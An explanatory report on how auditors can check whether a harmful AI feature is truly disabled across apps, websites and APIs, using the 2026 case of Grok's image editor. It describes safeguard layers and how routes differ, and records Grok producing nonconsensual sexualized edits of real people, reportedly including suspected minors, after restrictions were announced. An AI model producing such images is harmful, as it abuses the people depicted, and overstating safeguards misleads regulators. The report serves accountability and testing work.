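# Checking whether a harmful feature is really disabled across a company's apps, websites and APIs

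## How one capability reaches users by many routes, and where it can be switched off

A disablement claim is a company's public or legal statement that it has removed, blocked or restricted a feature. The claim usually concerns a product, but the harmful capability tends to sit in a model or service that several products share, so changing one product can leave the others unchanged. On 9 January 2026, for example, xAI limited image generation by its chatbot Grok on the social network X to paying subscribers, but people could still make pictures in the separate Grok app without subscribing, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). To test such a claim, an auditor has to know how a request travels from a user to the model and where the company can stop it.

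### One model, many routes

The model is a trained network that turns a written request, or a photograph plus an instruction, into an image or text. People can use the same model through a phone app, a website, or a bot that answers posts inside a social network. Software can send it requests through an API (application programming interface), and another company's product can forward its own customers' requests through that API. On every route, requests pass through checkpoints on the way to the model, and outputs pass through checkpoints on the way back. Some checkpoints cover only one route, while others sit directly next to the model and cover all of them.

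Each line is an access route, meaning any way a user or program can reach the capability. The products at the far ends make up a product family, which is the set of products, under one or several company names, that use the same model or service. OpenAI's image models, for example, serve a wide family. The Next Web reported that Images 2.5 was going out to users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex on every subscription tier, on desktop, mobile and web, and that OpenAI counts more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and the API. Other companies then build their own products on the API. When OpenAI opened an earlier model, gpt-image-1, to developers, one of its examples was invideo, a video-editing service whose customers might never learn which model generated their images.

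The Grok family is offered under more company names. xAI's *Image Overview*, a page for developers, describes image generation and editing by API. The network company Cloudflare lists the same image model in its own catalogue. Its *Grok Imagine Image* page labels the model "Proxied", meaning that Cloudflare passes its customers' requests on to xAI. Microsoft and Oracle have sold access to Grok's text models through their clouds. xAI has also changed its name, and published the later *Grok 4.5 Model Card* as SpaceXAI, so a search for "xAI" alone would miss part of the family.

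### The layers a request meets

A safeguard layer is one place where the company can stop a request. The first layer is the button or menu item. Removing it from the phone app stops people who would have tapped it there, but the website's button has to be removed separately, and API requests don't use a button.

The next control is the account or payment check. A paywall reduces the number of people who can use a feature but doesn't change what it produces for those who pay. It protects mostly by deterrence, since subscribers with card details on file are in theory easier to identify, as Fortune (2026) noted of the limit on X. Each route tends to have its own check. For example, developers may have to verify their organisation before they can use OpenAI's image models by API, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*. Once a partner firm has passed that check, its customers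 reach the models through the partner's account.

An age check has the same weakness, but more severely. It can cover every account whose holder's age the company knows or estimates, on every product that requires such an account. But an API request usually includes the developer's key and no information about the end user, so nobody checks the user's age unless the developer does.

A geoblock is a restriction that applies only to users who appear to be in certain countries. The service infers location from clues such as the network address, so it can wrongly block or allow a traveller or someone on a private network. On a partner route, the visible address may belong to the partner's server, which may be in a different country from the user. Location can also change a chatbot's answers where nobody has announced a block. *There Is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a study of moderation by language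 models around the world, found that users in different places got inconsistent access to information, with political content varying most.

The request filter checks the prompt and any uploaded picture before the model processes them. It covers every route if the company puts it directly in front of the model, but only one app if it is built into that app. Customers who use an API may also control part of the filtering. *Safety settings*, Google's guide for developers who use its Gemini models, describes adjustable filters for categories such as hate speech and sexually explicit material. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, these filters are off unless the developer turns them on. Developers cannot adjust Google's separate protections against harms such as the endangerment of children. OpenAI lets developers choose between standard filtering and a less restrictive setting. When Microsoft provides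 Grok 4, part of the safeguard exists only if the customer sets it up. On its page for the model, Microsoft tells customers to add Microsoft's content filter and warns that the model may produce kinds of harm the filter does not cover.

The model itself may also refuse. A refusal trained into the model reaches every route that uses the updated version. But a company can also put the refusal policy in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a product places ahead of the user's words, and the policy then reaches only the routes that include those instructions. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests with the policy in its system prompt. It also gives separate results for "Grok 4 API" and "Grok 4 Web", which amounts to acknowledging that the two need separate testing.

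In image products, the model that refuses a request may be different from the one that draws the image. In a chat product, a chat model reads the request and passes it to the image model. OpenAI offers developers that arrangement, but also lets them call the image model directly, with no chat model to refuse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) reports a test that replayed thousands of conversations in which hired testers had tried to get round the safeguards. With only the filters on requests and outputs, 95.5% of results stayed within policy; adding the chat model's refusals raised this to 97.1%. It also raised the share of acceptable requests that were wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%, which gives a company a commercial reason to set the chat model's refusals differently on different products.

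An output filter examines the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before the request reaches the image model, a check on the text and pictures going in, and a check on the picture coming out. OpenAI tested the full sequence with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For the larger of its two models, 89.1% of sexual prompts were blocked, 10.4% led to a harmless picture, and 0.52% led to a forbidden picture that reached the user. Across all categories, the harmless share was 77.0%. The system therefore relied mainly on blocking to stop sexual images, and a route without those checks would depend on a model that seldom turned such requests into harmless pictures. The card does not report separate figures for ChatGPT and the API.

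The last control applies after publication, when a social network can delete an image from its own pages and suspend the account that posted it. Deletion doesn't remove copies that users have saved or posted elsewhere, and an image returned by an API goes straight to the customer's software without appearing on the network.

### Four meanings of "disabled"

Companies use "disabled" for at least four situations. In the strict sense, the feature is *removed*, and no route offers it. OpenAI retired DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in May 2026 and shut down gpt-image-1 on 23 October, but this removed only the models. The company pointed developers to newer ones, and image generation continued under other names.

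A capability is *blocked for everyone* when the model could still produce the output but a layer common to all routes stops the request. Google's fixed child-safety protections work this way for all users of the Gemini API. Because the model can still produce the output, the block holds only as long as every route passes through that layer.

*Restricted* means that some people can no longer use the feature but others still can, as with paywalls, age checks and geoblocks. A company's statement that it has restricted a feature may be true even if a subscriber in an unaffected country can get the output.

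The weakest meaning of "disabled" is *discouraged by refusals*. The model usually declines, but it may comply on another attempt or in another setting. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful requests in chat, but 0.30 on AgentHarm, a test that gives a model harmful tasks to carry out as an agent. A company that calls refusals a "block" overstates the protection they provide.

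### Why routes drift apart

A feature can be blocked on one route and still work on another without anyone lying. One team may run the phone app and another the API, each with its own filters and release schedule. Companies often switch a change on for a fraction of accounts first, so two testers can correctly report opposite results on the same afternoon. Phones also keep an old version of an app until the owner updates it, and that version may lack the block.

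Partners retire models on their own schedules. According to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*, the company marked Grok 4 as deprecated on 15 May 2026 but scheduled its withdrawal for 15 August. The reseller Runware set an end date of 2 November 2026 for an older Grok image model and directed customers to its successor, according to its *Grok Imagine Image Quality*. A safeguard that the maker trains into a new version does not apply to requests still sent to the old one.

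Routes that once gave similar results can also diverge later. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, the model Grok 4.1 Fast scored about the same by API (74.8) as on the web (71.7). In another round, the API score held at 75 while the web answers fell to scores of zero and partial credit. The model name stayed the same, although something had presumably changed on the web side.

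The evidence suggests that the API is more often the laxer route, but not consistently enough for a tester to check only the API, and I would not want to guess which route is laxer in an untested product. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 sensitive statements on ChatGPT and Gemini through both the website and the API. An AI judge, GPT-4o, rated the website's answer as more restricted in 18% of pairs for each product, and the API's answer as more restricted in 9% for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. Human annotators found far fewer differences. They rated the website as more restricted in 6% of pairs for Gemini and 3% for ChatGPT, against 4% and 1% for the API, a difference of two statements for each product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found a much larger gap for ChatGPT-4o, which referred users to help 40 times more often in the chat interface than through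 the API. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller and reversed, with better behaviour through the API.

### What outsiders can see

A black-box test is run from outside, using only what the product returns. It can establish that a route produced a forbidden image, but rarely why it did. Inside evidence is material only the company can supply, such as settings, logs, code and records.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families, by website and by API. They used one network and one subscription tier per provider, opened a fresh browser session for every question, and submitted matching requests within seconds of each other. The API answers were still 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average. When the team added publicly circulated versions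 of the websites' hidden instructions to the API requests, the average size of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4 across the five models in that comparison. They could not observe several of the nine layers in which they say the routes can differ, including the exact version of the model that answered. Their questions measured accuracy, bias and flattery, so the results are limited evidence about image abuse. But outsiders checking for image abuse face the same obstacle, because they cannot rebuild the website from the API and test the copy.

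Some routes give the tester some information about why a request was blocked. When OpenAI's image API blocks a request, the error message can state whether the block came at the input or the output stage, and Google's error codes distinguish several reasons for a block. If an app shows only "something went wrong", the tester can't tell whether a safeguard or a fault caused the error.

### Ordinary use and determined effort

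Ordinary use means making a plainly worded request with a normal account, a current version of the product and its standard settings. Determined effort includes rewording a refused request many times, disguising one's location, seeking out an outdated version, or using a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards). Distinguishing between the two takes some judgement. For example, a developer's choice of the less restrictive filter in OpenAI's API seems closer to ordinary use because the option is documented, even though few members of the public will ever see it.

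Published failure rates often cover only ordinary use or only adversarial use. OpenAI warns that its image figures come from prompts chosen to be challenging and do not represent how often such prompts arise in everyday traffic. xAI reports both kinds of use for Grok 4.20, whose chat violation rate for harmful requests rose from 0.00 to 0.01 or 0.02, depending on the version, when users added a jailbreak. A tester who obtains a forbidden result has to report which kind of use produced it. If a plain request from a normal account was enough, a company that promised to take the feature away from the public has not done so. If it took an afternoon of jailbreaks, the company may have kept its promise, and the finding is evidence about how well the safeguard resists attack.

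## Grok's image editor in 2026: what was announced and what tests found

In late December 2025, X users began tagging Grok under photographs of other people, mostly women, and asking it to undress them. Grok's account replied publicly with the edited pictures. Elon Musk's xAI, which made Grok, also owned X. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026.

The public could reach the same capability in four other ways: an "Edit image" button on pictures on X, a Grok tab inside X, a standalone phone app and the website Grok.com. In August 2025, xAI added a "spicy mode" for sexual content to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, so it intended some of the sexual material the generator produced. Musk's companies restricted image editing twice in January 2026 and again by March. Reporters and researchers tested several routes within hours of the January changes and found that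 the restrictions mostly worked for Grok's public replies on X but failed elsewhere.

### What Grok produced before the restrictions

The first measurements came from counting the pictures that Grok's account posted. Genevieve Oh, an independent analyst of deepfakes (realistic fabricated pictures or videos of real people), downloaded every image reply the account made during one hour of each day from 31 December and ran the images through software that detects nudity and undress, according to NBC News' *Elon Musk's X limits some sexual deepfakes after backlash*. A longer analysis of a full 24 hours on 5 and 6 January found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), or 84 times the output of the five leading deepfake websites combined. Oh counted 7,751 in the hour sampled on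 7 January, so output was still growing two days before X acted.

The most widely quoted number, about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% of the sample was sexualized, which implies a total of about 3 million. With a sample that large, chance alone would move the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The definition of "sexualized" affects the total far more, because a slightly stricter rule about swimwear could remove hundreds of thousands of images.

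Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported The New York Times's own estimate, based on X data, of at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. They reported it alongside the Center's higher figure. The two figures are compatible because 1.8 million is a minimum and excludes images of men and children. Oh's rate of 6,700 an hour would also give about 1.8 million if it had held for 11 days, although Oh used different software and a different definition.

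AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit that investigates online platforms, examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. About 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, including 30 images of "young or very young" women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. The group also recovered 800 items made on the Grok website and app, which were much more graphic. Almost a tenth of these appeared to show very young people in sexual activity, but that share can't be applied to everything made there because the researchers saw only what they could recover.

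Counts of public posts measure volume but miss nearly everything people make privately in the app, on the website or in the Grok tab. A count may also fall just because fewer people are asking, as one would expect after a paywall. A handful of test requests can show that a route is open, but not how many people use it. The evidence from the following months includes both post counts and test requests.

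### 9 January: a paywall on public replies

On Friday 9 January, Grok's account stopped making images for X users who did not pay. When they tagged it, they got an automatic reply that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers", with a link to a subscription page. X and Musk issued no statement about the change, so this reply served as the announcement. Many headlines that day said xAI had put Grok's image editing behind a paywall.

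Hart's article for The Verge, *No, Grok hasn't paywalled its deepfake image feature*, showed that free users could still use the image editor, contrary to headlines saying only subscribers could. The Verge used free accounts to test the standalone website, the app and the Grok tab in X. Grok edited or generated a variety of images on request, including a complete undressing and a picture of Musk in a bikini. The "Edit image" button also still worked for free users on X's desktop website and in its phone app. Hart gave no count of attempts, but disproving the headlines' claim didn't require one.

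NBC News ran a similar check with photographs of a clothed person who had agreed to the test. The standalone app put that person in a revealing swimsuit and in sexualized settings, and the Grok tab in X still complied with similar requests, in both cases without requiring payment.

In its public replies, by contrast, the account had largely stopped producing sexualized images of identifiable people when NBC News reviewed them on Friday morning. A paywall can't fully explain this, because subscribers could still ask for such images. X later told the trade magazine Campaign Asia, in *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*, that the change had limited photo editing to paying users and had also stopped those users from putting people into revealing clothes. X had therefore made two changes to the reply account, but its automatic message mentioned only the paywall.

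Samples of the account's output support X's explanation. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* reports that the share of such images on X had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, which the group took as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, using its own definition, had put the sexualized share at 65% for the period up to 8 January. The restriction to subscribers could explain part of a drop that size, but probably not most of it.

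### 14 January: X's statement

X's Safety account published a fuller statement, titled "Updates to @Grok Account", on Wednesday 14 January, the same week Britain was bringing into force a law against creating intimate deepfakes without consent. Peters reproduced the statement's main passages that evening in a Verge article, *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*.

X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from letting users edit images "of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It said the restriction applied to all users, "including paid subscribers". X also confirmed that creating and editing images through the Grok account on its platform were "now only available to paid subscribers", a limit it said was meant to hold abusers accountable.

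A separate passage, headed "Geoblock update", began "We now geoblock the ability of all users to generate images of real people". The block covered images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" made "via the Grok account and in Grok in X", but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". A day later, Kapoor (2026) quoted the same version for the German broadcaster DW in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*.

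Other versions soon appeared. The Associated Press, in a story carried by PBS, quoted a longer list of clothing that included underwear "and other revealing attire". By 16 January the first sentence was circulating with the account described as "the @Grok account on X globally", as in Creative Collaboration's *X reportedly still allows Grok-created, sexualized images despite new ban* (2026), and NBC News quoted that version in April. X seems to have edited its post within two days, though neither outlet mentioned an edit. The change matters to anyone checking the claim because the later version explicitly names X and covers every country.

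X's representatives described the scope in ways that didn't quite match the text. X told the magazine Campaign that the worldwide restriction applied to Grok within X and not to the standalone app, but that the geoblock would cover all Grok products, including the app. The published passage on the geoblock names only the account and "Grok in X". An X spokesperson told the magazine WIRED that they understood the geoblock to apply to X's app and website. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found it confusing that X had announced a geoblock alongside a general ban on much the same images. Readers have to parse the statement closely to work out which routes X promised to close, and later tests covered routes both inside and outside its apparent scope.

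### The tests of 14 to 19 January

In the first test, on Wednesday evening, hours after the statement, reporters from The Verge used a free account in the Grok app to generate revealing images of a person in a bikini. Musk had attributed earlier problems to user requests and to occasional "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts". But Peters described the images as relatively easy to get, so the test was much closer to ordinary use than to a determined attack.

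WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed* gave the clearest comparison between routes. AI Forensics had gathered around 90,000 Grok images since Christmas. Its lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, said that only verified accounts had been able to generate images on X since 9 January and that bikini images of women had become rare there. X appeared to have "disabled the functionality". However, the group could still produce photorealistic nudity on Grok.com. Grok Imagine also produced a bikini image when Bouchaud uploaded a photograph of a person who appeared to be a woman and asked for one.

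Using free accounts on the website in Britain and the United States, WIRED's reporters removed the clothing from pictures of two men without meeting any apparent restriction. When they requested the same kind of edit in the app in Britain, they were asked for their year of birth, and Grok then generated the image. Anyone willing to enter an adult's birth year could pass this check. The British results also suggest that the geoblock either did not cover the standalone products in Britain or was not yet working there. X had told Campaign that it would cover them once the new law applied.

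Bouchaud reported that Grok's standalone website and app blocked some attempts to create explicit content. On a pornography forum whose members used Grok Imagine, some said their methods still worked after a few tries, while others complained that nothing had worked for the past two hours. One user in Britain reported that Grok was moderating everything across four accounts. Anonymous forum posts are weak evidence, but complaints from people who wanted the feature to work are some reason to think that xAI was tightening filters outside X that week, though unevenly.

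Two news organisations also checked the "Edit image" button on X. On Thursday morning, the Associated Press confirmed that free users could still edit images with the button, as well as on the standalone website and app. It also generated images of people in bikinis with a free account in California, but did not specify which of the three routes had produced them. Matthews (2026), writing for The Washington Times, found the button still open to free users that afternoon, but described only image editing in general. The two checks therefore show that the paywall had a gap on X itself, but not whether the button would still undress someone.

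Guardian journalists used the standalone app to turn photographs of fully clothed, real women into short videos of the women stripping to bikinis, then posted the result to X. They saw no sign of moderation, and anyone with an account could view the clip within seconds. The block on Grok's replies didn't prevent this because the app made the video and X only hosted it. The Guardian's account covers the period just after posting, so X may have removed the clip later.

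Musk asked on X whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation", and several users replied with undressing pictures or videos that appeared to come from Grok. He also said that, with adult content switched on, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults but not of real ones, with variations according to each country's law. A nude picture from Grok was therefore not, by itself, proof of a broken promise. Most of these testers avoided this problem by starting from a photograph of a real person.

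The company could not use its stated policy to defend images of children in the same way. On 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine material that showed people it suspected were minors. It passed the material to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French organisation that reports illegal content to platforms. Musk had written on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok.

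### Reuters counts its attempts

The January tests showed that routes were open but not how reliably they produced the harmful result. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) gave the first substantial count of attempts. Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women, some in the United States and some in Britain, sent Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked it to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented scenarios in which that person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not agreed. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, and Grok produced neither.

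Grok produced a sexualized image in 45 of 55 cases in the first batch, sent between 14 and 16 January, and in 29 of 43 in the second, sent on 27 and 28 January. The failure rate, meaning the share of test requests for which the supposedly disabled feature still produced the harmful result, fell from 82% to 67%. Reuters could not tell whether the decrease came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance, and batches of this size are too small to rule out chance. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what they had changed between the batches.

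According to The Independent's long report on the investigation, *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, 31 of the first 45 images followed a warning that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45 cases, the reporter had said that the image would be used to degrade the person. These scenarios make the result worse for xAI, because a model that took account of such statements should have refused these requests more readily than a request for a bikini with no context. The published figures don't show whether the warnings had any effect, because they don't include how many of the ten unsuccessful requests also contained one.

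Across both batches, Grok failed to produce a sexualized image 24 times, but it said the request was inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others, it gave no response, returned a generic error message, or generated pictures of different people who seemed to be artificial. Some of the 24 cases may have resulted from faults rather than safeguards. If so, the editor was less protected than a safeguard failure rate of 67% or 82% implies, because the same request might have succeeded a minute later.

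Reuters also sent identical or nearly identical requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All of them declined, usually with a warning about consent. Other companies' systems could identify these requests as abusive, so xAI was not facing an unsolved technical problem. The rivals were not necessarily secure, since Reuters did not keep pressing the chatbots after they refused, and Campaign Asia noted earlier reports that ChatGPT and Gemini could also edit people into more revealing clothing.

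The published totals do not separate the app, the website and the Grok tab, which is the main limitation for comparing routes. Reuters did report separately that Grok's public account was no longer producing the earlier flood of sexualized images, which agrees with AI Forensics' findings. xAI replied to Reuters' detailed questions with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies".

Relying on the company's assurances, the Philippines lifted its block on Grok on 21 January and Malaysia did so on 23 January, days before the second batch of tests.

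### February: photographs of men

In early February, a Verge reporter tested Grok with photographs of himself. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reported that Grok removed his clothing for free in the app, through the chatbot on X and on the standalone website, which did not require an account. This is the last published test that covered several routes separately. The result for the chatbot on X is important because the company had said it no longer allowed such edits there.

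Engadget suggested that "maybe" xAI had protected women and not men. The evidence for this is thin. WIRED's own tests in January used pictures of men, while Bouchaud's upload and the Guardian's videos involved women or people who appeared to be women. Reuters had testers of both sexes but did not publish separate counts for men and women. Nobody seems to have tested for a difference by sending matched photographs of men and women through the same route on the same day. The use of men's photographs also has a practical explanation, since a male reporter can test his own picture without needing anyone else's consent.

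### March to June: a wider paywall and fewer tests

By 19 March, xAI had restricted Grok Imagine on the website and app to SuperGrok subscribers. This ended the free access that almost every earlier test had relied on. The restriction may well have deterred some abuse, but no published test measured what subscribers could still produce there afterward.

The paywall also kept out some of the people who look for abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child sexual abuse imagery, told NBC News in April that its analysts could not search for criminal material behind Grok's paywall. It therefore did not know what users were generating.

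NBC News again counted public posts for *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*, which described dozens of sexualized images and videos of real people posted to X over the previous month. Many of the women were pop stars or actors, and Grok had put them into more revealing clothes or sexual poses. None was naked, and none appeared to be a minor. Some of the posts came from Grok's own account and others from users who had made the images with Grok.

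NBC News found dozens of images in a month, compared with thousands an hour in early January, and said that the number appeared to have decreased significantly. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Oh downloaded everything the account posted during a fixed hour, whereas NBC News used X's search function and warned that finding every public example was difficult. Its reporters also saw Grok refuse or ignore many sexualized requests. The requests that succeeded generally came from users trying to get round the January restrictions, so the finding partly reflects how hard those users tried. But the examples were easy to find, and some involved methods that many users had copied, so the effort required can't have been great.

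xAI asked to see the findings, and by the next day most of the images had disappeared from X. This showed that X could remove specific posts quickly once a news organisation had identified them. It revealed nothing about whether Grok would still make new ones. After publication, X said that it strictly prohibited the use of its tools to undress real people. It listed safeguards that included monitoring of public use, analysis of attempts at evasion, prompt filters and frequent model updates. In a Dutch court case the month before, the company had taken a more modest position, arguing that it could not prevent all abuse.

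The Center for Countering Digital Hate also said in April that it was still finding nonconsensual deepfakes. Oh believes Grok was the largest generator of nonconsensual synthetic nudity both before and after the restrictions, but the research is still under way, and the claim is hard to test while so much of Grok's output is private.

In June, WIRED reported that Grok was hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. WIRED also found fully explicit Grok Imagine videos of what appeared to be synthetic women. Those videos may have been within xAI's rules, since its terms of service banned harmful and abusive uses but said that the system might generate "sexual situations". That explanation does not extend to the deepfakes of real women. A deepfake that is still hosted proves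 that the company has not taken it down, but it must have been created after the restriction to prove that the editor still works.

Researchers told WIRED for the June report that filters added since January appeared to have reduced the amount of "undress" content. This is the best available evidence of improvement beyond Grok's public replies, though it rests on experts' impressions rather than a count.

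### Results by route

The table compares the published results. "Produced" means that the testers obtained a sexualized or undressed image of a real person. A blank cell means that none of these testers reported a result for that combination.

| Route | 9 January | 14–16 January | 27 January to early February | March–April | June | October to early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's public replies on X | Subscribers only; sexualized images largely stopped (NBC News) | Undressing apparently disabled (WIRED) | Earlier flood had ended (The Independent) | Many requests refused, some fulfilled (NBC News) | | |
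| "Edit image" button on X | Produced, free account (Hart) | Editing open to free accounts; undressing unclear (PBS, Matthews) | | | | |
| Grok tab in X | Produced, free account (Hart) | | Produced, man's photographs (Engadget) | | | |
| Standalone app | Produced, free account (Hart) | Produced, free account (Peters) | Produced, man's photographs (Engadget) | | | |
| Grok.com | Produced, free account (Hart) | Produced, free account (WIRED) | Produced, man's photographs, no account (Engadget) | | Deepfakes still hosted (IBTimes UK) | |
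| Grok, no breakdown by route | | 45 of 55 requests (The Independent) | 29 of 43 requests (The Independent) | | | |
| xAI's API | | | | | | |
| Other companies' products | | | | | | |

Public replies, which outsiders could watch without sending requests, have the longest run of results. The restrictions also worked best there. The company may have concentrated on the route that was causing the most visible damage, or it may have mainly been responding to bad publicity. Tests from outside can't separate the two explanations.

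The empty rows for the API and for other companies' products are a serious gap. The reporters tested only what the public could open on a phone or computer, so their results don't show whether undressing was blocked for developers' accounts or partners such as Cloudflare. Nobody published a clear retest of undressing with the "Edit image" button after 9 January. This gap is smaller, but it is awkward for X because the button is part of its social network.

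The last column is blank. No news organisation or research group appears to have published a new test of the editor since October. The British communications regulator Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation that month, and *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued over the images in November. The most recent direct tests of the app and website date from February, before the wider paywall and several new versions of Grok, so public evidence doesn't show whether, in December 2026, a subscriber could still use either one to undress someone in a photograph.

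## Turning the announcement into testable statements and listing every route

The standalone Grok app produced a bikini picture hours after X's statement of 14 January. The harm was plainly continuing, but X could reply that it had promised nothing about that app. To help avoid this kind of dispute, the tester rewrites the announcement as separate statements, each of which a test could refute, and then lists every route to the capability, including any the company left out.

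### Splitting the claim

A tester can ask seven questions about any claim that a feature has been disabled: which product it covers, which action, whose images or data, which content, which users, which countries, and from what date. The tester records the company's exact words beside each question. If the company gave no answer, the tester leaves the space blank, because even a sensible guess would attribute to the company a promise it never made.

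News reports often fill those blanks by accident. Cyber Daily's *X claims fix of Grok nudity generation* (2026) quotes the main passages of X's statement but summarises one as limiting the "edit image function" to paying subscribers. X had limited only editing done "via the Grok account on the X platform". The "Edit image" button is a different route, and it stayed free. A tester who relied on the summary would have accused X of breaking a promise it had not made. The original statement can also change, as X's post apparently did within two days, so the tester should save a dated copy.

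### X's statement, phrase by phrase

X began by announcing "technological measures to prevent the Grok account from allowing" certain edits. Read strictly, "the Grok account" is the account that replies publicly when someone tags it. That reading excludes the "Edit image" button and the Grok tab within X, the separate app, and Grok.com.

X did not say which safeguard layer it meant by "technological measures", so nobody could tell whether the change would reach other routes. The phrase also describes an effort rather than a result, so X could truthfully say it had implemented measures even if one edit in fifty still succeeded. The tester therefore has to decide before testing whether to read the claim as "never" or "rarely". "Never, in ordinary use" seems fair here because X went on to call the change a restriction that applied to everyone.

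X forbade "editing", which starts from an existing picture, whereas generating can start from words alone. The difference is small in practice. According to xAI's *Image & Video Overview*, a developer page updated in November 2026, one model does both and can combine up to five source pictures in a single request. A new scene built around a photograph of a real person could count as either editing or generating. X also mentioned only images, although the same family of tools turns photographs into video.

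X's phrase "images of real people in revealing clothing" could mean that Grok would no longer put people into revealing clothing, or that it would no longer edit pictures of people already wearing it. The second reading is the literal one, and it would protect someone in a beach photograph but not someone in a winter coat. Cyber Daily read the phrase literally and described a block on using the edit function on people in bikinis or underwear. The Associated Press took the first meaning, and *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) refers to edits that "portray" people in such clothing. X almost certainly meant the first, because the public complaint was about undressing, but a careful tester would still ask X to confirm it.

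A restriction on images of "real people" requires the system to judge whether a person exists. When a subscriber replied to X's announcement by asking Grok to put the post itself in a bikini, Grok's account published a picture of a woman in one. Molla writes in *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis* that she did not appear to be a real person, so the picture did not contradict X's statement. A test therefore needs a photograph of a known person.

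"Revealing clothing such as bikinis" is open-ended. It presumably includes underwear, and also nudity, even though nudity isn't clothing. It's less clear whether it includes gym wear or a fully dressed person in a sexual pose. The tester should write down in advance which pictures will count, and keep sexual poses as a separate category because X did not mention them.

X was clearest about who the restriction covered, saying it applied to everyone, "including paid subscribers". But a developer who pays xAI four cents an image through the API may not count as one of X's users.

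X didn't say when the new rules took effect. Its reply account's behavior had already changed in the days before the announcement, even for subscribers, according to *Elon Musk's Grok can no longer undress images of real people*, a CNN report on the Canadian news site CP24. A test from 12 January may therefore have run under the new rules, so comparing it with a test from 15 January would not reliably show what changed. X also didn't say whether its promise covered products it had yet to launch.

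### The worldwide block and the geoblock

X paired the worldwide edit block with a geoblock on generating similar pictures "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The geoblock would seem unnecessary if Grok refused such edits everywhere, so readers reconciled the two in different ways.

Kurtenbach read the geoblock as limiting the whole promise, so Grok would stop making these edits only where they were illegal. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, distinguished the passages by action, with X blocking altered pictures worldwide and newly generated ones only where the law forbade them. The passages could also differ by product, with a worldwide block on the Grok account and a geoblock extending to the Grok tab, which X called "Grok in X".

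The result of a test depends on which reading is used. Suppose a subscriber in a country with no relevant law uses the Grok tab to edit a clothed photograph into a bikini picture. X has broken its promise if DeepLearning.AI's reading is right, but not if Kurtenbach's is. The same edit made in Britain is much harder for X to excuse, because Britain was one of the places where the geoblock applied, according to TechSpot, a technology news site, so it makes sense for a tester with a limited budget to start there.

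X named no countries in the passage about the geoblock, and "illegal" could refer to making the picture, asking for it or sharing it. X also didn't explain whether it would determine a user's location by the network address, the country on the account or the phone's app store.

### The resulting statements

The table restates X's promises and two related remarks as statements that a test could refute. Where the original wording is ambiguous, the table uses the most plausible reading. "Revealing picture" means a picture of a real person in a bikini, underwear or similar clothing.

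| | Statement to test | Who said it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grok's public reply account will not edit a photograph into a revealing picture for any user in any country | X's published statement | One such edit in a public reply |
| 2 | Grok's public reply account will not make or edit any image for a user who does not pay | X's published statement | Any image made for a free account |
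| 3 | Grok's public reply account will not generate a revealing picture for a user in Britain | X's published statement, with Britain as a covered country | One such picture |
| 4 | The Grok tab in X will not generate a revealing picture for a user in Britain | X's published statement, with Britain as a covered country | One such picture |
| 5 | The standalone app and Grok.com will not generate a revealing picture for a user in Britain | X's representatives, speaking to Campaign | One such picture, once the new British law applied |
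| 6 | No Grok product will produce anything illegal in the user's country or state | Musk's post of 14 January | One illegal picture from any route |

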